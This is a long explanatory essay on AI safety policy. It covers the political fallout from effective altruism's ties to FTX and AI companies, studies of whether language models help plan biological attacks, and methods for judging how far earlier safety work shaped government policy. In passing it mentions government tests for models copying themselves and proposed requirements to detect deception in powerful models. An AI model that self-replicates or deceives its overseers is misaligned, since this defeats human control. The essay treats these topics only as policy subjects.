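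Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was effective altruism's most famous donor. When his Future Fund launched in February 2022, it planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by September, about a fifth of it for AI safety. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) quoted their open letter, in which they said they were "devastated" that many promised grants would probably go unpaid.

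A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. FTX's new managers went to court to get records of the $6.5 million that FTX had given to the Center for AI Safety.

Leaders of the wider movement were accused of having known about Bankman-Fried's fraud, or of failing to notice it when they should have. TIME reported in March 2023 that several of them had heard warnings about his conduct years earlier. Effective Ventures, the charity group that housed the movement's central organisations, hired a law firm to investigate. The firm found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures also agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

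There is no sign that the AI safety researchers who took FTX money had any part in the fraud. But FTX had also bought a $500 million stake in Anthropic, so critics could easily link a convicted fraudster to a leading AI company.

### The OpenAI board

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. VentureBeat noted that the board members from outside the company all had connections to effective altruism. One of them, Helen Toner, worked at CSET, and another, Tasha McCauley, was affiliated with RAND. Many people concluded that believers in AI doom had tried to wreck the company.

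The connections were real, but the claim that they motivated Altman's dismissal was a guess. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for part of those five days, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI agreed in March 2024, and blamed a breakdown in trust. Six months after the dismissal, Toner said that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. By then she and McCauley had lost their seats, and most people had settled on their own explanation.

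### Politico and the money

Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* a month before Altman's dismissal. The article's account of Horizon's fellows and RAND's grants was damaging mainly because it also described links to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and its programme officer Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, its former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president and had once been roommates with her brother, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive.

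Nobody seriously disputed these facts, but people disagreed about whether they amounted to a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funder has a stake. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought licensing would entrench the few companies able to cope with it.

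Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, called the idea of a financial motive "misguided". He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing that June, which was also awkward for the critics.

Raji and Levine could both be right about licensing, since a rule can cost a large company money and still keep smaller rivals out. The critics' best point was that the fellows' backing should be fully public. David Skaggs, a former chairman of the board that oversees congressional ethics, wanted this, and it would have been reasonable even if everyone's motives were good.

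Sella Nevo of RAND gave VentureBeat an innocent explanation for ties to effective altruism. Effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience of the subject had probably dealt with them. A government looking for experienced people in 2023 could therefore hardly avoid the association.

### Paul Christiano and NIST

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over Paul Christiano's expected appointment to the new US AI Safety Institute. They reportedly feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and one source claimed he had been rushed through the hiring process. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources and included no reply from Christiano or the Commerce Department.

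Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano as "extremely qualified" for the work on weapons Biden's order required. He also sympathised with NIST's scientists, who were used to careful measurement and now had to test for hypothetical risks. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo went ahead with the appointment in April, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. No NIST scientist is publicly known to have resigned over it.

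The story grew as others repeated it. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* called the dispute a mutiny. *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation*, in the conservative magazine The Federalist, stated that Christiano believed in a "50/50" chance of AI causing human extinction. Christiano had spoken of a 50% chance of "doom", but in more specific written estimates from April 2023, he gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 20% chance that most people would die in that time.

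### Senator Cruz's letter

Ted Cruz turned the press reports into a political inquiry with a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. Most of the letter's evidence on RAND's role in drafting the order and on Open Philanthropy's funding came from Politico. Cruz added his own accusations that the order was a plan to control speech and that RAND had already helped the Biden administration censor social media.

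The Senate Commerce Committee letter shows that the Department of Homeland Security paid RAND for research on misinformation in 2021 and 2022. But Cruz cited no post that RAND had helped to remove, and studying misinformation isn't the same as censoring it. He also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although its money came mainly from Moskovitz. Cruz gave RAND two weeks to name everyone there who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. RAND later said that Matheny personally had no role in the order.

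### Warnings about biological weapons

Some of the field's claims were a second liability. In 2023 advocates often cited biological weapons as a concrete example of the danger of AI. In a classroom exercise at MIT that June, chatbots suggested four possible pandemic pathogens in an hour to students without scientific training. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it couldn't show that the chatbots made any difference. In July Amodei told senators that within two or three years AI might supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon, and so allow many more people to attempt a large attack.

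In January 2024, RAND published a controlled test of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Twelve teams of three played terrorists planning an attack, with three teams assigned to each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model. The teams had up to seven weeks, and each member could work for up to 80 hours. Experts rated how workable the plans were on a nine-point scale, and RAND found no statistically significant difference between the ratings of plans made with and without a model.

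With so few teams, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably increase the risk, but warned that it had not measured how close they were to doing so. The result is some evidence against the charge that donors had bought RAND's conclusions, because it undercut one of the main worries of Open Philanthropy, which had given RAND $10 million for biosecurity the previous May.

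OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and a research group called Active Site ran other comparisons.

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 100 biology experts and students answer questions about making a biological threat | Those with GPT-4 were slightly more accurate, but not significantly |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | People write plans for acquiring a biological weapon | Average score of 63% with Claude Opus 4, and 25% with only the internet |
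| AISI, 2025 | Non-experts write a protocol for recovering a virus | 4.7 times the odds of a workable protocol with AI |
| Active Site, published in 2026 | 153 novices carry out related laboratory work over eight weeks | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, and 6.6% with only the internet |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. This suggests that AI models helped people write plans much more than they helped beginners do the work by hand. But Active Site ran its trial in the summer of 2025, and today's models are much better.

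Claims that the chatbots of 2023 already made biological attacks easier were overstated, or at least lacked good evidence. Amodei's forecast has held up better. Less than two years after his testimony, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help with such attacks, and the second International AI Safety Report noted that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule it out for their models either. These were precautions, and tests still don't show that AI would enable a novice to carry out an attack, so it isn't yet clear whether the worst of the early warnings were right.

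An early warning can still do harm if officials stop listening before the danger arrives. NIST's April 2024 draft on generative AI had already cited RAND's result as reassurance. The Daily Beast reported that the second Trump administration broke up several government teams that had worked on biological threats, and it described a later change of course as an embarrassing reversal. Exaggerated warnings about AI are not known to have caused either decision.

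### Leicht's case against moving early

Anton Leicht thought biological weapons were an example of a general mistake. He argued that safety advocates had used the attention that followed ChatGPT to seek binding rules for dangers that mostly did not exist yet. They hedged carefully in writing, but after a few hurried meetings and some press coverage, officials remembered only the dire scenarios. When tests then found little immediate danger, the advocates, in his view, lost credibility. Leicht cited no poll or named official as evidence for this.

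Early rules are also politically weak because companies notice the paperwork at once, while the benefit is avoiding a disaster years later. Leicht thought this made it easy to assemble a broad opposition, and that the opponents of SB 1047 would organise faster next time because they now knew one another. Support from Hollywood's actors' union also made it easier to portray the bill's backers as wanting to slow AI down for their own reasons.

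Leicht would have put more effort into institutions such as AISI. They attracted little organised opposition when they were founded, built up expertise, and could speak with authority once the risks became concrete. He conceded that his argument was weaker if AI might become dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents as a warning.

Events since January 2025 support only part of this. Trump revoked Biden's order, as Leicht had feared. But binding law has lasted better than he expected. The EU's duties for general-purpose AI are in force, and California and New York passed their own laws in 2025. California's law grew out of the fight over SB 1047 but was much weaker than that bill, so the opposition did have an effect.

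Britain's AISI has been more stable than its American counterpart. It survived a change of government and is still testing models. Within a month of Trump's inauguration, Fortune (2025) reported that planned layoffs might close the American institute because most of its staff were still on probation. The institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but has had trouble keeping a director. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who had helped Dan Hendrycks create the MMLU exam, then replaced him while he was still joining. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported in July that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. The Standing, a small policy tracker, reports in *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) that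 CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations before officials told it to stop.

Leicht could fairly reply that the American institute was vulnerable because it was tied to Biden's order, whereas Britain founded AISI without passing any rules. But AISI has also never faced a government as hostile to its founders as Trump's administration was to Biden's. Such institutes are easy to set up, but a new administration can easily change what they do if no law protects them.

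### Effective altruism as an enemy

In 2026 the administration itself took up the criticism, which had earlier come from magazines and a senator's letter. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded in a post, reproduced in *Department of War*, accusing the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The dispute was about the terms of a contract, and Hegseth's reference to effective altruism was mainly a convenient insult. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic replied that it supported every other lawful use of AI for national security.

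By September, effective altruism had become a regular target. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) described attacks by leading figures in the administration. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials were casting effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort to make Amodei the face of AI doom. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), critics called the campaign a distraction from the public's growing worry about AI. According to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026), Amodei now denies any link to the movement, though many consider him a key figure in its early days.

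Finding Republican allies has not ended the suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports an accusation that the movement had hired half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections "to provide them cover". Yet more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking the president to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. The White House also included Anthropic in its agreement on outside auditors despite the attacks.

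### What the costs amounted to

In spring 2025, most Americans had not heard of effective altruism, Open Philanthropy or FTX. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, surveyed about 5,600 adults that season. About 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. After checking people's explanations, the researchers estimated that only 1% to 2% knew what effective altruism was. About 4% had heard of Open Philanthropy and 16% of FTX.

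Among the few who knew the movement, at least 65% viewed it favourably. Those who had also heard of FTX rated the movement lower, though they may have differed in other ways too. The survey was done well before the White House's 2026 campaign, so awareness may have risen since.

FTX's collapse did much more damage inside the movement. *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a 2023 collection of surveys, includes one in which over 30% of members had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. In a comment on the collection, a contributor reported that of 951 members who had rated their satisfaction before and after the collapse, 43% were less satisfied afterward and 4% were more satisfied.

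Nobody seems to have polled congressional aides and officials on these ties, though they matter more to AI policy than the general public does. The same collection mentions claims that people working in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX, but these are hearsay. Leicht's account of lost credibility is one observer's impression.

Burns is the clearest case of a lost appointment. The Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. An official quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Christiano got his job despite the reported revolt. The largest documented financial loss was the Future Fund, which disappeared because FTX was a fraud, not because anyone objected to AI safety. RAND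 may also have lost a federal grant. In December 2023 House members from both parties criticised NIST for its secrecy about planned research funding, and much of the concern was about RAND, but it is unclear whether the criticism changed the outcome.

Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm had opposed SB 1047, gave $25 million each. This fits Leicht's prediction that the opposition would return better organised. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, described the growing sums on that side in October.

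The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the spending against Bores may have helped defeat him but didn't produce a nominee who opposed regulation. Leading the Future was also fighting Bores over the laws he supported, so its spending is better evidence that seeking regulation draws opposition than that old ties to effective altruism do.

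AI committees spent $79 million across 68 congressional races. Shortly before the November election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and linked this caution to public anger over data centres and jobs. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race that autumn was $4.8 million, in support of a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

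## How much of the outcome earlier preparation explains

Official texts, hiring records and published letters show that governments and companies used a fair amount of the earlier AI safety work, but they may have done much the same without it. A minister who hired an AI safety researcher might otherwise have hired a cybersecurity expert and ended up with much the same institute. Measuring the difference the earlier work made would require knowing what would have happened after ChatGPT without it.

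### Is the surge a natural experiment?

Social scientists who can't run an experiment sometimes look for a natural experiment, in which an event outside their control exposes some cases to a cause and not others, as if at random. The political scientist Thad Dunning points out in *Standard natural experiments* (2012) that researchers discover such situations more than they design them.

Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, gives an unusually clear example of a natural experiment. Texas state senators drew slips of paper from a bowl to decide whether their next term would last two years or four. The two groups differed only by luck, so she could compare them to see how shorter terms affect senators' work. Most researchers have no such lottery and have to argue that chance played a similar part. Titiunik thinks they often make this argument too loosely, and she wants them to identify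 an outside factor that gave every case some chance of going either way.

In *Natural Experiments in the Social Sciences*, Dunning judges a natural experiment by how plausible it is that the assignment was as good as random, how credible the model behind the comparison is, and how relevant the event is to the cause researchers want to study.

It is hard to use the surge after ChatGPT to measure how much earlier preparation mattered, because who had prepared what wasn't random. The timing of the surge surprised most people, but it didn't determine what they had worked on. Researchers chose their own subjects, often because a problem looked solvable or a funder cared about it, and governments may have favored the same subjects for the same reasons. Some people prepared because they expected a surge, as Dan Hendrycks says he did. The field also had some influence over ChatGPT itself, since safety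 researchers had helped develop the method OpenAI used to train it.

Comparing cases is a difficult way to measure how much earlier preparation explains the outcome, because the cases affected one another. Governments watched each other closely, and Spain may have copied Biden's compute figure into its draft of the EU AI Act. We also can't observe what would have happened without ChatGPT or without the earlier work.

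The safety work done before 2023 combined papers, money, friendships and trained people, so even a clean comparison of countries with more and less of it wouldn't show which part mattered. *When Natural Experiments Are Neither Natural nor Experiments* reviews four studies in which an outside event really was random, and finds that each still needed further, doubtful assumptions.

The drafting of the AI Act offers the closest thing to a natural experiment. The Council settled its position too soon after ChatGPT's release to react to it, and postponed the rules for general-purpose AI. Parliament voted six months later and included specific duties for foundation models. Advocates had been asking for such rules since well before either vote, so the difference suggests that ChatGPT had a large effect. But Parliament might have wanted stricter rules than the Council anyway, and the comparison can't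 show how much preparation mattered, because the advocates' work preceded both votes.

*Natural Experiments and Pluralism in Political Science* (Crasnow, 2015) uses Mary Morgan's distinction between natural experiments and "Society's experiments", striking events that people can investigate without isolating a single cause. The surge fits the second category better. One example is the singer Kate Smith's 1943 radio marathon, after which sales of American war bonds jumped. The sociologist Robert Merton studied how the whole campaign had worked instead of testing one hypothesis about it. Researchers who study the surge this way can describe how things happened but can't measure how much each cause contributed.

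### Would regulation have come by default?

Shortly after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Matthew Barnett argued on an AI safety forum that the field had misjudged the public. Governments were already acting while AI still had very little effect on the economy, whereas many stories about AI catastrophe assumed that society would ignore the danger until too late. Barnett thought the timing showed that impressive language models had prompted governments to act, rather than a special push by effective altruists. He expected rules to get stricter as AI spread, and advised the field to worry less about whether regulation would happen and more about its quality.

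Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Congress has not passed any so far, but the forecast runs until 2035.

One critic replied that these policies did not "just happen", because people, many of them from the safety field, had put a huge amount of work into them. Another thought Barnett was assuming success too early, since a Republican president might reverse the order and Rishi Sunak would probably lose the next election. Both happened, although AISI survived the change of government in Britain.

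A third participant suggested a comparison with China, where worries about extinction had less influence. China regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022, and in 2023 it required companies to check their training data and red-team their generative models. If China did this without a strong AI safety movement, Western governments might also have required some testing without one. But another participant noted that China's red-teaming standard defined bad behaviour very differently and didn't focus on catastrophes.

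This suggests that the groundwork had more effect on what governments tested for than on whether they tested. The evidence is only suggestive, because China differs from Britain and the United States in many other ways. Chinese officials had also paid some attention to the larger dangers. A 2018 standards paper called for assessing AI systems that might threaten people.

Other evidence suggests that public attention can move politicians without much help from specialists. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes research by Daniel Schiff on social media and the US Congress, which found that public attention to AI tended to come before congressional attention, but only when people were discussing AI's economic effects. Discussion of its ethics had no such influence. Public attention may therefore explain why Congress held hearings, but it doesn't explain as well why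 senators asked about machines escaping human control.

Leicht, who thought safety advocates had moved too early, saw no obvious sign in December 2024 that their campaign had greatly improved the chances of comprehensive safety legislation by 2028. Leicht reasoned that AI systems that did moderate harm would probably arrive before seriously dangerous ones, and that those harms would alarm people even without the campaign.

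Events in 2026 give Barnett and Leicht some support. Within two months of Anthropic announcing Mythos, its unusually capable hacking model, Trump ordered officials to develop tests of models' cyber abilities. By December the White House had got six companies to promise to use outside auditors. The government apparently acted because it found the model frightening, even though it disliked the people who had been warning about such models. The evidence isn't clear-cut, because the government already had a testing centre left over from the first surge.

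### Companies, security and ambition

Signé reports an argument that large technology companies have become "super policy entrepreneurs", able to promote one problem over another, present their own products as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research that support it. This fits the White House commitments of July 2023, which were voluntary and close to what several companies said they were already doing. It fits the fight over European rules less well, because there the companies mostly tried to narrow or weaken rules that others had proposed. Lobbying explains why so many of the rules were mild better than it explains why governments wanted rules at all.

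National security explains more, especially in Washington. Shearer and Davies note that people increasingly describe AI as a strategic technology for the "geopolitical and economic ambitions" of states. The American chip controls predate ChatGPT, and the testing that continued under Trump mostly covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and foreign models. A government worried only about rivals and enemies might have set up much the same tests, though it would have had less reason to check whether a model could copy itself. But this explanation overlaps with the earlier preparation, since CSET was a security think tank funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy.

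Personal and national ambition also played a part. In June 2023 Wired-Gov's *AI governance must balance creativity with sensitivity* described Sunak as about to talk to Biden about Britain's role in international AI regulation. Britain had competition for that role. Ulnicane's *Governance fix* examines the Bletchley summit alongside early efforts on generative AI by the G7 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. A prime minister who wanted to lead on something new could have hosted a summit even if nobody had written about AI risk. The earlier safety work helps explain why this summit was about dangerous frontier models and not, say, jobs.

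### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon had a theory of policy change in which both the shock and the preparation can matter. As *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains, he described three "streams" that run mostly separately. In the first, people notice problems. In the second, specialists develop solutions, often without knowing which problem they will end up solving. The third is politics, which determines whether officials have the motive and opportunity to act. Major change is likely only when all three meet, during a policy window that usually closes quickly.

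Preparation matters in this theory because attention shifts much faster than policy can be developed. Specialists may spend years discussing an idea and making it cheaper, more practical and more acceptable to the people who would have to approve it. Advocates then "lie in wait" with their solutions until a suitable problem comes along. Export controls on chips and NIST's risk framework fit this pattern quite well. The field's main concerns about superintelligence mostly don't, because nobody had turned them into proposals officials could adopt.

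Kingdon also thought that attention to a problem may last only if policymakers know that a solution exists. Barnett assumed that language models created the attention and advocates merely directed it, but if Kingdon is right, the existence of ARC's tests and people who could run them may also have helped keep ministers interested. Signé mentions a related finding by Thomas Birkland that the same dramatic event can have different effects, depending partly on whether organised groups are ready to use it.

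The theory can explain nearly any outcome afterwards, because the only test of whether the streams met is whether a government adopted the idea. Cairney and Zahariadis call it a "flexible metaphor" and ask whether researchers can identify the causal effect of its parts. Later writers have made it a little more precise. According to Signé, some of them distinguish a window for getting a proposal onto the agenda from a second one for getting it adopted. California's SB 1047 got through the first window, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Better preparation might have produced a better bill sooner, but it wouldn't necessarily have changed his mind.

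The AI policy window also stayed open longer than Kingdon's work would suggest. ARC Evals and Anthropic wrote their policies on dangerous models within ten months of ChatGPT's release, and governments were still interested when the policies were finished. An early start is less valuable when the window lasts two years than when it lasts two months.

### How Britain changed course

British policy changed greatly in 2023, from light regulation in March to a safety institute and a summit on catastrophic risks in November. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes the shift to a sense of crisis and to the idea that AI threatened humanity as a whole. Cheung stresses the role of ideas in policy, so in this account the way people described the new models matters as well as what the models could do.

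Bostrom and others had been describing AI as a threat to humanity for years before the sense of crisis emerged, so their groundwork played a real part in the outcome. In *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, Cheung (2024) warns that "the public interest" is a vague phrase that can make particular uses of technology seem legitimate. Officials who said they were protecting humanity could change direction without saying whose interests came first.

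ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* quotes two think-tank analysts, Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar, who called the focus on existential risk "expedient but misguided" and preferred the approach of early 2023. Their complaint supports Cheung's description of the change, but not any particular explanation for it.

The government announced its taskforce more than a month before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have caused it. The pause letter could have played a part, since it came out a month before the taskforce was announced. The statement might still have helped turn the taskforce towards safety, since ministers had at first described the taskforce partly as a way to build up British AI.

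Advice also came from outside the safety field's usual circle. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* proposed a body called Sentinel that would combine AI research and regulation unusually closely. AISI matches the proposal only partly, because it does the research but isn't a regulator. An official who had never heard of ARC could still have read the proposal and decided that Britain needed something like a state AI laboratory.

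### Prepared and unprepared work compared

If preparation mattered a lot, ideas that were ready in November 2022 should have done better than ideas that weren't. The table compares some of each.

| Item | State in November 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's risk framework | Nearly finished | Biden's order built on it, and NIST still maintains it |
| Training compute as a measure | Well established | Laws in the EU and California use it |
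| Tests for self-replication | A team existed and was developing them | AISI adopted similar tests |
| Berkeley's guidance on catastrophic risks | Written | NIST left most of it out of the framework |
| A promise by AI companies to share extraordinary profits | Proposed in detail, but without a usable clause | No known use |
| Policies for holding back dangerous models | Not written | Sixteen companies made related promises in May 2024, but Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause |
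| A state institute for testing AI | Not planned in any detail | Britain founded one within a year |
| Checks on foreign cloud customers | No proposal for AI training | The US drafted rules but never finished them |
| Licences for frontier models | No usable legal text | Not adopted |

Three of the first five items and two of the last four were put to official use. That is too few items to support a percentage, but the results count against the idea that governments could only use work that was already prepared. Muehlhauser's twelve ideas also count against it, because none was ready for use in April 2023 and half had some counterpart in policy by the end of 2024.

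The prepared items might have done better than the others even if nobody had started on them early. People tend to prepare what is easy to prepare, and a voluntary framework is easier both to write and to adopt than a licensing system.

Comparing tasks that the same order gave to the same department can reduce this problem. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to produce a generative AI companion to NIST's framework and to propose rules on foreign cloud customers. NIST, which is part of the department, already had the framework and a working group, and it finished the companion on time. The department had not finished the cloud rules when Trump revoked the order. This looks like a benefit of preparation, but the cloud rules would probably have taken longer anyway because they would have been binding, while the companion was voluntary guidance.

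Preparation may also have affected when things happened more than whether they did. Without ARC Evals and the taskforce's other partners, Britain could have hired security firms and academics and built its own tests. That might have taken six months longer, or two years. Models improve so quickly that either delay could matter, but nobody has a good way to estimate how long the delay would have been.

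### How to weigh a single piece of evidence

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single case by examining the steps that led to it. For each piece of evidence, the researcher asks how likely it would be under each explanation. Even striking evidence doesn't help decide between two explanations if it is equally likely under both.

The arithmetic is simple:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if preparation mattered ÷ chance if it didn't)

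The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher thinks an earlier paper is as likely as not to have influenced a clause in a law, so the odds are 1 to 1. The researcher then finds an email in which the clause's drafter asks for a copy of the paper. Say the chance of finding such an email is 0.6 if the paper influenced the clause and 0.2 if it didn't. The email is three times as likely if the paper had an influence, so the odds become 3 to 1, and the probability that it did rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

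Finding no email is evidence that the paper didn't matter. With the same invented numbers, the chance of finding none is 0.4 if the paper mattered and 0.8 if it didn't, so the odds that it mattered fall to 1 to 2, a probability of about 0.33. This assumes the researcher could search the drafter's emails. If only one in ten such emails ever becomes public, the chances of finding one drop to 0.06 and 0.02, and finding none lowers the probability only to 0.49. RAND's unpublished drafts for Executive Order 14110 are in roughly this position, so their absence from the public record is almost no evidence of how much of the order RAND wrote.

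A second, independent email of the same strength would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. A newspaper article about the first email would not change the odds. Similarly, Senator Cruz's letter adds little evidence beyond Politico's reporting on RAND, because it relied on that reporting.

By this test, the Berkeley researchers' phrases in NIST's final framework are strong evidence that they influenced it. The shared figure of 10^26 operations is weak evidence of borrowing.

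In real cases, researchers have to put their own numbers on the strength of the evidence, and their choices can greatly change the result. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical scholar with twelve pieces of evidence about the collapse of a democracy. Nine suggest that elites were responsible, including a very incriminating memo, and three point to weak institutions. If the scholar judges the evidence to be strong, the odds favour the elite explanation by 156,250 to 1, while a more cautious colleague gets about 15 to 1 from the same evidence.

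López and colleagues propose counting the evidence for each side instead of guessing its strength. Nine pieces of evidence for the elites and three for the rival explanation then favour the elites by about 21 to 1, or by 2.7 to 1 on the assumptions most favourable to the rival. Counting removes some of the guesswork, but it gives a vague similarity the same weight as a copied sentence unless the researcher gives one of them extra weight.

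Process tracing also can't estimate the net effect of an intervention, though it can show how and why a cause produced an effect, according to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the development research institute IIED. For example, an email could prove that a drafter copied a clause from a safety paper, but not that the law would have lacked a similar clause without the paper.

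### The failures nobody recorded

Anyone who traces the policies of 2023 back to their origins will overestimate how often earlier preparation succeeded. Successful work can be found through laws, job announcements and grateful acknowledgements, while failed work may have left only a private document or a meeting that nobody mentions again.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people prepared 100 ideas and 20 of them influenced policy. A researcher finds 18 of the 20 successes, because they left records, but only 16 of the 80 failures. Since 18 of these 34 ideas succeeded, the researcher concludes that preparation works 53% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

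Even a slight bias in the search can overturn a close result. In the example of the fallen democracy, López and colleagues set the rival explanation aside if the odds against it are at least 20 to 1. If the search was just 1% more likely to turn up a document blaming elites than one blaming institutions, the odds fall to that threshold. Such a small bias matters here because the evidence had barely passed the threshold. But a search for signs of AI safety papers in later work is surely biased by much more than 1%.

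The bias runs in both directions. An adviser who changes a minister's mind in conversation may leave no record, and RAND had good political reasons to play down its work on Biden's order. But funders such as Open Philanthropy and opponents such as Senator Cruz both had reasons to make the safety field sound influential, the funders to show that their grants had an effect and the opponents to argue that a small network had captured the government.

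### Which records and interviews would help

The most useful documents would be RAND's dated drafts for the executive order and the White House's own versions. Comparing them would show which sentences RAND supplied and which it only agreed with. RAND could publish its drafts at any time. Otherwise, the public can request Biden's presidential records from January 2030, although he can keep some confidential advice closed for up to twelve years after leaving office. British government files normally reach the National Archives after about 20 years.

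Notes from the final EU negotiations in December 2023 could show who asked for the threshold of 10^25 operations and why. For AISI, the taskforce's early job descriptions and candidate lists would show whether officials sought out safety researchers or hired whoever was available.

Interviewers should ask officials where an idea came from before showing them any paper that resembles it, because seeing the paper can easily create a false memory. They should also ask what the officials would have done if the paper or the person hadn't existed. The answers would be guesses, but the earlier work probably mattered less to a drafter who already had two other proposals than to one who had none.

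Dealing with selection bias requires starting with the early ideas rather than the outcomes. Someone could take the collection of 443 AI policy ideas that a researcher began in mid-2022, pick 50 at random from those recorded before ChatGPT's release, and find out what happened to each. The sample would include forgotten ideas, and the people who proposed them are much easier to interview now than they will be when the archives open.
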